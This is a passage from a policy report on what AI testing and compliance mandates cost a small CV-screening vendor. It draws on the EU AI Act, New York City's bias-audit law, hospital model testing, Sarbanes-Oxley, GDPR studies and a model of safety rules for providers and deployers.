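The firm has more time to comply, but almost as much work to do. Lewis Silkin notes that the duties on risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment remain the same. Small and medium-sized firms can use simplified documentation, and the amendments extend some of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. The European Commission also plans guidelines on which parts of the quality management system smaller companies may simplify. Until the guidelines are published, the firm can't tell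 how far its set-up costs will fall.

BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the launch of one of the missing standards, which covers the quality management system, in July 2026. According to BSI, a firm that follows it can presume that its system conforms to the Act. This should reduce spending on legal advice, though the firm still has to write the procedures and follow them.

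A system lawfully on the market before the deadline is also exempt from the new duties, according to Cooley, as long as its design does not change significantly. The example firm probably can't rely on this exemption for long, because it has to switch models every year or so and a regulator might well regard a new model as a significant change.

### Forecasts and exemptions in the United States

The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated in 2024 that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After narrowing the draft in 2025, it lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion. Neither figure separates out the cost of testing, and much of the package has nothing to do with AI.

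From 1 January 2027, the California rules require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, to notify people beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, in some cases, let people opt out. The rules exempt most small firms because the underlying privacy law mainly covers businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million or those that trade in the data of at least 100,000 residents or households. The example firm would almost certainly fall below the revenue limit, but its larger customers would exceed it and may ask the firm for the information they need to comply.

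Colorado repealed its requirements before they took effect. Its 2024 AI law would have made companies that use high-risk systems assess the systems' impact, including the risk of discrimination. It exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees that did not train the system on their own data. This would have helped a small employer using the CV assistant but not the firm that developed it. The state replaced the law in May 2026, and the new version drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

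The replacement law focuses on telling people when automated technology has influenced an important decision. It covers job applicants, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026), so employers in Colorado who use the CV assistant will probably have to comply. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

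### The example firm's legal costs

The table below adds the cost of the EU's legal requirements to the example firm's test budget. It uses the low-case cost of testing both versions and the study's figures for a 20-person firm that assesses itself, converted at $1.15 to the euro. "Paperwork" covers the quality and security systems, staff training, the technical file and, if the firm starts from nothing, the salary of the person in charge.

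| First-year cost | Both systems already in place | Neither system in place |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $92,000 | $92,000 |
| Paperwork | $13,000 to $27,000 | $157,000 to $226,000 |
| Total | $105,000 to $119,000 | $249,000 to $318,000 |
| Share of a $2 million payroll | 5% to 6% | 12% to 16% |

A firm that starts with neither system would spend more on paperwork than on testing. If it also faced the high-case testing cost of $500,000, its total could reach $726,000, or 36% of payroll. The table treats Versions A and B as one product, and a second technical file would add about $7,000 to $21,000.

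The paperwork estimate is probably too high for such a small company. It includes a full-time compliance employee because Cobbaert's medical-device maker needed one. If a quarter of one person's time were enough, the firm would spend $103,000 to $172,000 on paperwork in the first year. But the study's wage of €32 an hour is well below the $50 to $100 used in the firm's test budget.

Paperwork accounts for an even larger share of the cost after the first year. Retesting costs about $11,000 a year in the low case, while a full-time compliance employee costs about $72,000 even at the study's wage.

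The firm can also cut testing more easily than paperwork, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum number of test cases. A firm short of money could drop the comparison of suitable men and women and still produce a complete technical file, but it could not tell from its test whether the assistant overlooks suitable women.

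## What New York employers and US hospitals did when testing was expected

Nobody can compare the EU forecasts with actual behaviour until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. But New York City has required tests of hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers have searched for the results. US hospitals have also reported in a national survey whether they test the software that predicts their patients' risks. Few of these tools seem to be built on foundation models. Still, like the example firm's customers, the employers and hospitals had to decide whether to test software that somebody else had usually written.

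### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, according to the *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

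These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) recounts that lawmakers first planned to make vendors responsible but later changed their minds. The example firm would therefore have no duty of its own in New York, but its customers there would probably ask it for an audit.

The audit compares applicants by sex, race and combinations of the two, but doesn't check whether the tool picks suitable people. It measures the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. For tools that give scores, an applicant "passes" by scoring above the sample median.

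Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to an employer that uses Version A, and 102 men and 48 women score above the median. The pass rates are 51% and 48%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.48/0.51, or 0.94, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the employer interviews only the 30 highest scorers, and 25 of them are men. So 12.5% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, which gives a ratio of 0.4. The audit only has to report the 0.94. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the law's measures for failing to match how employers use their tools in ways like this.

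The law also sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

The calculation needs little more than a spreadsheet. If the whole audit took 120 hours, as long as Asenion's broader test of the hiring agent SAVOS in Singapore, it would cost $6,000 to $12,000 at the example firm's rates of $50 to $100 an hour. This estimate leaves out the time the employer spends collecting data.

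Collecting the data can be the hard part of an audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, who said that vendors were reluctant to release data and that confidentiality agreements blocked access. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race, and one assumed that half its applicants were women. The city also changed its draft rules to use the median score instead of the average, which caused further delay and extra work.

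### How many employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice about their tools. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

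These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which employers it covers. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other factor
- lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's

Two employers could use the same version of a hiring tool, and only one might need an audit. An employer with no visible audit may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, have posted the report where nobody can find it, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

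A longer search, which took hundreds of hours, found more audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

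### What the audits contained

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the audit leaves them out of the ratios. Some information was missing in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, and several audits left out far more applicants than they counted.

The effect can be large. If x applicants are missing, a group's true pass rate lies between two limits:

passed / (applied + x) ≤ true pass rate ≤ (passed + x) / (applied + x)

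The lower limit is the group's pass rate if all the missing applicants belong to it and failed, and the upper limit is its pass rate if they all belong to it and passed. Of the 100 women, 48 scored above the median. If 50 more applicants did not give their sex, the women's pass rate could be anywhere from 32% to 65%. At 32%, against the men's 51%, the women's impact ratio would be 0.63. At 65%, the women would have the higher pass rate, and the men's impact ratio would be 0.78.

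Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Employers without enough real data may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some of this test data gave no information about the tool and made a failed test very unlikely. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same pass rate.

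The audits had simpler faults too. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for. The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

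### One audit for many employers

New York lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which could reduce what each employer pays. If ten of the example firm's customers shared a $12,000 audit, each would pay $1,200. Pooling also helps employers with too few applicants to fill the groups on their own.

Some large companies appear to have shared audits in this way. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. The reports did not explain the overlap, and some of it could also be due to coincidence or a shared analysis. In many pooled audits, readers can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

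Pooling can also hide bias completely. Suppose one employer's tool passes 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and another's passes 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 for the group it passes less often. Together they pass 100 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, so the pooled ratio is 1.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found this pattern in real data. The vendor pymetrics scored applicants on short computer games and processed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. If these applications had passed at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 would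 have gone forward.

The more informative analysis needs far more applicants. Even with 4.2 million applications, only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough Black applicants who had stated their race. A 20-person vendor would have enough for very few positions, so although it could offer its customers the pooled audit cheaply, it could hardly ever offer the more informative analysis.

Combining different kinds of jobs can hide disparities between men and women even within one organisation. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. A New York-style audit would have found no problem, but the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

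### Why so few audits appeared

Cost probably put some employers off. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. But Fortune 500 companies can easily afford a $12,000 audit, and almost none of them published one. Price also can't explain why clients of several auditors declined to post audits they had already paid for, even though they knew the tools were covered.

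Legal exposure can explain why employers did not publish their audits. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio below 0.8 to start building a case, and the law does not protect employers that publish. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider a fine for not publishing less risky than publishing the evidence. In their sample, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would break the four-fifths rule. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. Some employers therefore probably published selectively, but not all did, since 53% of the audits in the later and larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8.

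The risk of being sued is changing. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces disparate-impact law, describes the Trump administration's attack on that law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. The law forbids hiring practices that screen out a group without good reason, even unintentionally. But private lawsuits continue. In a case against the software company Workday, a judge ruled that a vendor can count as an employer under federal law when it screens applicants for its clients (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The example firm does the same kind of screening.

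Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them also matters. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer can often avoid the audit at no cost by telling recruiters to give the score no more weight than an interview or a reference, so even a low price may discourage testing. Missing audits may therefore result from both cost and discretion, and counting them can't separate the two effects.

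On paper, the fines can exceed the price of an audit. They range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that cared only about money would pay $12,000 for an audit if it thought the chance of a full year's maximum fine was above about 2%.

In practice, the chance was probably much lower. New York's State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same set. When they made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached DCWP.

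The 32 companies were not a sample of New York employers. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that they came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city was therefore checking the employers that had made some effort, not those that had published nothing. (Timko and Schmidt's own firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and gains if enforcement becomes stricter. It also produced all the reports with duplicated results that Gerchick and colleagues found.)

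DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, although applicants who never learn that a tool scored their CVs are unlikely to complain.

This may change under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

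If many more audits appear while their price stays the same, that will suggest weak enforcement was the main reason for the shortage. But federal discrimination policy is changing at the same time, which could also affect the number of audits.

The evidence on large employers suggests that legal risk, discretion and weak enforcement explain their behaviour better than cost does. There is much less evidence on small employers. The law applies to employers of any size, but the Cornell sample came mainly from organisations that had hired the university's graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. These counts would miss a ten-person company that wanted a screening tool but gave up because of the audit. They would also miss most employers that dropped a tool to avoid the law, though one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York.

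### Which hospitals test their software

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 American hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey, which covers the resources of both hospitals that test models and those that don't. They found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those users had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

Most of these tools are narrow programs that calculate a risk or a forecast from a patient's records, and are not built on foundation models. Of the hospitals that used the tools, 92% used them to predict how inpatients' health would develop, 79% to find high-risk outpatients and 51% for scheduling, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

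Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy. Local tests matter because a model can do much worse in a hospital than its vendor reported, as the sepsis model did in some hospitals.

Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed models themselves. This fits the idea that testing depends on money and skilled staff, but each association has other explanations too. A hospital that builds a model already has the data and people to test it. One that belongs to a system can rely on a central team. A profitable hospital may be better managed, and might test more even if testing were free.

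A small hospital may also have too few patients for a precise test, however much it spends. Suppose a model should catch 90% of patients who develop a certain complication. To measure that rate to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 138 patients who had the complication. A large hospital with 700 such patients a year can collect them in about ten weeks, but a rural one with 14 a year would need nearly ten years. It could pool its records with those of similar hospitals, but the average would not show how the model performs at each one, which was also the problem with averages in New York.

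Poor hospitals may also respond to the cost of testing by not using the software. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Use was lower among small, rural and independent hospitals. If the hospitals least able to test the software are also the least likely to use it, comparing only hospitals that use it will understate how much resources affect testing. Caution about untested software may partly explain the slower adoption, but so may the price of the software or old computer systems.

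A hospital that reports testing may not have tested every model it uses. In the 2024 data, most hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Both sets of figures are also self-reported, and a hospital may count a brief check as an evaluation.

Hospital records often already show what happened to each patient, while the example firm has to pay recruiters to decide which candidates were suitable. Many hospitals did not test despite this large advantage, so cheaper labels alone might not persuade the firm's customers to test either.

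Nong and colleagues recommend technical support, assessment tools and training to help poorer hospitals use predictive models safely. Their survey can't show whether this help would work, because it only compares hospitals that already differ in many ways. A fairer test of whether money is the obstacle would be to offer a paid analyst to randomly chosen hospitals and compare them with the rest a year later.

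## Whether compliance costs favour large firms

A testing mandate can also change which firms enter the market. Even with its quality and security systems in place, the 20-person firm would spend at least $105,000 on testing and EU paperwork in its first year. If its revenue were $3 million, that would be 3.5% of revenue. A competitor with the same product and bill but 100 times the revenue would spend 0.035%.

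### The "Little Tech" argument

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and campaigns against laws that it thinks burden small companies most. In *The Little Tech Agenda* ("Little Tech" means start-ups), Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue that companies which become dominant then seek regulation that keeps newcomers out, and that this has produced a government-enforced monopoly or cartel in market after market. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, adds that a large company may be able to assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a start-up can't. In Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he says that some of the companies his firm invests in may not have a general counsel.

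A modest fixed cost can deter entry because most new products fail. Suppose a hiring tool costs $300,000 to build and has a one-in-five chance of becoming a business worth $2 million. Its expected value is $400,000, so an investor would fund it. If the start-up must also spend $105,000 on testing and paperwork before its first sale, the total cost rises to $405,000 and the investor would decline. An established company would have to spend the same amount on a new product, but it already has customers, so its chance of success is probably higher.

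Andreessen Horowitz mostly objects to laws on training models, and the example firm doesn't train any. Perault would rather regulate how people use AI, and the CV assistant is one such use. But he mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, rather than require new tests. The fixed-cost argument applies equally to testing mandates for deployers and for model developers.

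Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* replies that Andreessen Horowitz spends money on politics to promote its own investments. That is a good reason to check the firm's claims against other evidence, but it doesn't change the calculation of compliance costs.

### The case for testing small firms too

An applicant rejected by a biased tool loses an interview whether the vendor has 20 employees or 20,000. A small vendor can also affect many people, because software is easy to copy. The vendor pymetrics, for instance, handled millions of job applications within a few years. Exempting vendors with few staff from the law could therefore leave many applicants unprotected.

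Testing may also help small firms sell. An employer choosing between a famous vendor and an unknown one may pick the famous one to be safe, and a certificate that employers trust would help the unknown firm compete. A firm could buy such a certificate voluntarily, so this benefit alone doesn't justify a mandate. A mandate adds something only if employers can't tell good certificates from bad ones, or if untested rivals would otherwise undercut the firm on price.

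Lawmakers can also exempt the smallest firms or ask less of them, and defenders of strict rules often accept this. At a 2025 hearing on US accounting law, Representative Brad Sherman defended the law's audits but thought it made some sense to raise the size limit for exemption.

### A model of regulating providers and deployers

The burden on a small deployer also depends on what the law asks of its model provider. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to compare rules for the provider, the deployer or both. The simplest version of their model has four steps:

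1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The provider builds a model with safety level x, at a cost of x².
4. The deployer raises the safety level to y, at a cost of (y − x)², and sells the product for y.

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The price rises with safety, so customers are assumed to notice safety and pay for it. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. With an equal split, the profits are:

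provider's profit = y/2 − x²

deployer's profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next improvement would cost more than its half of the revenue that improvement brings in. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. If the law requires the deployer to reach 0.49, the provider can stop spending on safety, because the deployer must make up the difference or leave the market. The product is then slightly less safe than without the law, and the deployer stays in business with almost no profit, since it spends 0.49², or 0.240, and receives 0.245.

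| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the provider | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the deployer | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the deployer reduces safety. A minimum above 0.50 can't reduce safety, because it requires the product to be safer than it was without the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule backfires. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the provider's share is larger.

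When the law binds both companies, both can earn more than they did without it, because it makes their promises to spend more on safety enforceable. Each would gain if both spent more, but without the law neither can trust the other to do so.

The model has no fixed costs and no competing deployers, so it can't show whether large deployers drive out small ones. But in the model, a weak duty on the deployer alone can eliminate nearly all of the deployer's profit while raising the provider's, which is another way a rule could favour a large company. This looks less likely for the example firm. Its provider has thousands of customers outside recruitment and would hardly cut safety spending over a new rule for European hiring tools. Employers also can't easily see how safe a CV assistant is, so the price may not rise with safety as the model assumes.

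### Accounting controls since Enron

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a useful older case because it also requires companies to pay for checks. Congress passed it after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. All publicly traded companies must assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. Larger ones must also pay an outside auditor to examine those controls.

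GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, finds that large companies pay more in total but less relative to their size. It cites a 2023 survey in which companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on compliance, excluding auditor fees. Those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $1.1 million would pay 0.055% of revenue, while one with $20 billion that spent $1.8 million would pay 0.009%.

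Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands are exempt from the auditor's examination, and so are most companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion are exempt for up to five years. To estimate what the exemption saves, GAO followed 98 companies that lost it between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, after a rise of $80,000 the year before.

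The sample was too small to represent all companies, and the fees exclude extra work by a company's own staff. One biotechnology company expected its audit fees to rise from $500,000 to $1 million and its internal costs by $400,000. At the 2025 hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Ann Wagner, said that the examination can cost over $1 million a year and that such costs "do not scale". Her figure is close to the biotechnology company's estimate but far above GAO's median.

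The evidence on what the examination achieves is mixed. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5% of the small exempt companies had to make a major correction to their published accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of medium-sized companies that had the examination. The rate was 4.0% for newly listed exempt companies, but young companies may make more mistakes anyway, so the exemption may not be the cause. GAO also reviewed 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023. Of the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. But all these companies had already made an error, so the sample can't show whether exempt companies make errors more often.

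At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), Abigail Allen, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, presented a study of young, fast-growing companies. She and her co-authors found that the examination led these companies to spend less on research and produce fewer and less influential patents. Mature companies' accounts improved under the law, but the study found no improvement at the young ones. Sherman replied that checks are cheaper than another Enron or WorldCom, whose collapse he thought had cost investors well over $200 billion.

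GAO's report also contains some evidence on whether certification helps unknown firms. One study it cites found that newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties sold their shares at a larger discount than similar companies had before Congress relaxed the rules, which suggests that investors pay less when companies disclose less. But the relaxed rules covered more than the auditor's examination, so the discount may not reflect the missing examination alone. Another study found that the vast majority of 312 eligible companies still chose the relaxed rules, apparently because most thought the extra assurance cost more than it was worth.

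Certificates can be wrong, too. Auditors had warned of weak controls at only 34% of companies that later had to correct their accounts. A certificate for a CV assistant would help honest small vendors only if the test behind it caught a larger share of problems.

Sarbanes-Oxley is an imperfect guide to AI testing, partly because the two involve different harms. False accounts mainly hurt a company's investors, who can't lose much if the publicly held shares are worth little. An exemption based on the value of those shares therefore exposes investors only to small losses. The number of applicants a CV assistant can harm doesn't depend on its vendor's size in this way.

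Second, Sarbanes-Oxley compliance gets more expensive as a company opens offices and grows more complex, while the example firm's test stays the same size however many customers it has. The burden of AI testing therefore shrinks quickly if a vendor grows.

AI testing could also become cheaper, whereas companies' internal spending on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. Most of the saving would have to come from human work. The example firm could cut that work by a quarter to a third if models drafted test cases and did some of the grading, which would reduce the large competitor's advantage but not remove it.

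### Compliance costs across the US economy

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. They would if most rules worked like a fixed cost. The researchers rated how far each of 19,636 work tasks involves complying with regulation, then applied the ratings to data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent at least 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

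The share spent on compliance was highest in firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The share was therefore about 25% higher in the largest firms than in the smallest.

Exemptions can leave mid-sized firms with the highest compliance costs relative to wages, even when compliance is a fixed cost. Suppose a rule costs $300,000 a year for each firm with at least 300 employees and exempts smaller firms, and each employee earns $100,000. A firm with 100 employees pays nothing, one with 500 pays 0.6% of its wage bill, and one with 5,000 pays 0.06%.

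Weak enforcement could produce the same pattern, because some small firms may ignore the rule and spend nothing on it if inspectors rarely visit. To separate the effects of exemptions and enforcement, Trebbi and colleagues used changes in federal agencies' rules and inspections that affected some firms more than others. They found evidence that exemptions matter, but none that uneven enforcement does. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, differences in legal requirements accounted for 97% of the gap between small and medium-sized firms.

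The study shows that governments can protect small firms from fixed costs, and that on average the US has done so, but not that a new rule without exemptions would be harmless. The EU's AI Act lets small firms simplify their documents but still requires them to make sure a high-risk product is accurate, so the example firm can't expect the protection that small American firms have under other rules.

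The method also omits some of the costs that matter most to start-ups, including one-time set-up costs and payments to outside lawyers and consultants, on whom a firm without a compliance department may rely heavily. It covers only existing firms, so the data exclude founders who gave up because of the rules.

### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives better evidence on firms that never start. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and reduced the number of new ones by 47.2%.

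Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps. In December 2017, Google had announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April, all before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had to follow the same law but lost no apps in the quarter when the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, so it had fewer left to remove.

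The reply makes the estimate of lost apps hard to trust. It also weakens the estimate for new apps, since a stricter review by Google would have kept some of them out. But about 750,000 more apps disappeared between 19 May and October 2018, and some of those losses may be due to the law. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

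The GDPR may also have helped large firms by changing whom their customers trusted. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated.

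The drop in the number of vendors was temporary, according to MediaPost's *Fruit of GDPR Less Vendor Competition*. It was largest in advertising, where the average number of vendors per website fell from 4.35 to 3.29.

This study is probably the closest match to AI testing, because the vendors' customers are businesses that can get into legal trouble themselves. An employer worried about the AI Act could drop a 20-person vendor and keep a well-known one without looking at either firm's tests. The small vendor would then lose sales even if compliance cost it nothing, and a trusted certificate would help it more than an exemption.

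Estimates of the GDPR's total cost are smaller than the app study suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one study that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and another that found a 0.1% to 0.6% rise in production costs. According to the paper, the uneven burden on small firms is better established than any estimate of the total cost.

Unlike a testing mandate, the GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps relied on to sell advertising. In the survey of German developers, 38% of those who earned money from advertising reported lower revenue. Testing a CV assistant costs money but doesn't take away its main source of income, so a testing mandate would probably harm start-ups less than the GDPR harmed apps.

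### Fewer new products or fewer bad ones

A testing mandate is supposed to keep some products off the market, so a fall in the number of products doesn't by itself show that the law did harm. Whether it did depends on which products disappear. Suppose 100 start-ups would each launch a hiring tool, and 30 of the tools are badly biased. A free and perfect test would remove those 30 and leave the 70 sound ones.

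Now suppose compliance is so expensive that the 40 start-ups with the lowest expected sales give up. If expected sales are unrelated to bias, 28 of their tools would have been sound and 12 biased. The test then removes the other 18 biased tools, so no biased tools remain, but employers can choose from only 42 sound tools instead of 70.

Janßen and colleagues explain that a new cost affects existing and new apps differently. Developers know how much an existing app earns, so the cost mostly removes apps with few users. They can only guess how much a new app will earn, so a higher cost also stops some apps that would have been very popular. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

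But a successful app in this study is one that was widely installed. A widely installed app can still misuse its customers' data, so the study can't show how many of the missing apps would have protected users' privacy. Apps did become less intrusive after the law took effect, although that trend had already begun.

A regulator could get better evidence on hiring tools by recording why products leave the market. The law works as intended when a vendor withdraws a tool after a bad test result, but a vendor that gives up before testing may be a loss. If most withdrawals came before any test, compliance costs would be a likelier explanation than bad results.

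### Where to draw an exemption

An exemption can keep the fixed cost from falling on the smallest firms, but it makes growing past the threshold expensive. If the duty began at 50 employees, a firm with 49 would pay a year's salary plus $105,000 to hire one more person. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* warns that firms may choose to stay small for this reason. Wagner told the 2025 hearing that some companies already plan their growth and fundraising to avoid the auditor's examination.

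Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue against basing exemptions on a model's training cost or computing power, since a small company may spend heavily on training. They prefer to exempt developers with revenue below a threshold, because a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. They consider the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal too low and the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal more promising.

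The example firm, with revenue of $3 million, would be exempt under either threshold. But a $100 billion threshold would also exempt almost every specialist seller of hiring software, including large ones that can easily afford to test. It would do little to help small vendors compete with those companies, and applicants would lose the protection of the test.

Revenue also poorly predicts how many people a product can harm. The example firm might score a million applicants a year, while a manufacturer with revenue of $300 million scores 5,000 with its own tool. A revenue threshold of $100 million would exempt the firm and cover the manufacturer, while a threshold of 100,000 applicants a year would do the opposite. A law can use both kinds of threshold, as California's privacy law does.

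Testing rules don't need a sudden threshold, because the size of a test is easy to adjust. The law could require a rough test at first and a more precise one as the number of applicants grows. To measure Version A's agreement with recruiters to within 10 points, a start-up would need only 35 labelled CVs, which would cost about $600 to $2,000. Once it had enough customers, it would have to label 384 CVs, which would reduce the margin to 3 points. The start-up's first applicants would have weaker protection than later ones, since a test of 35 CVs can miss all but the largest faults.
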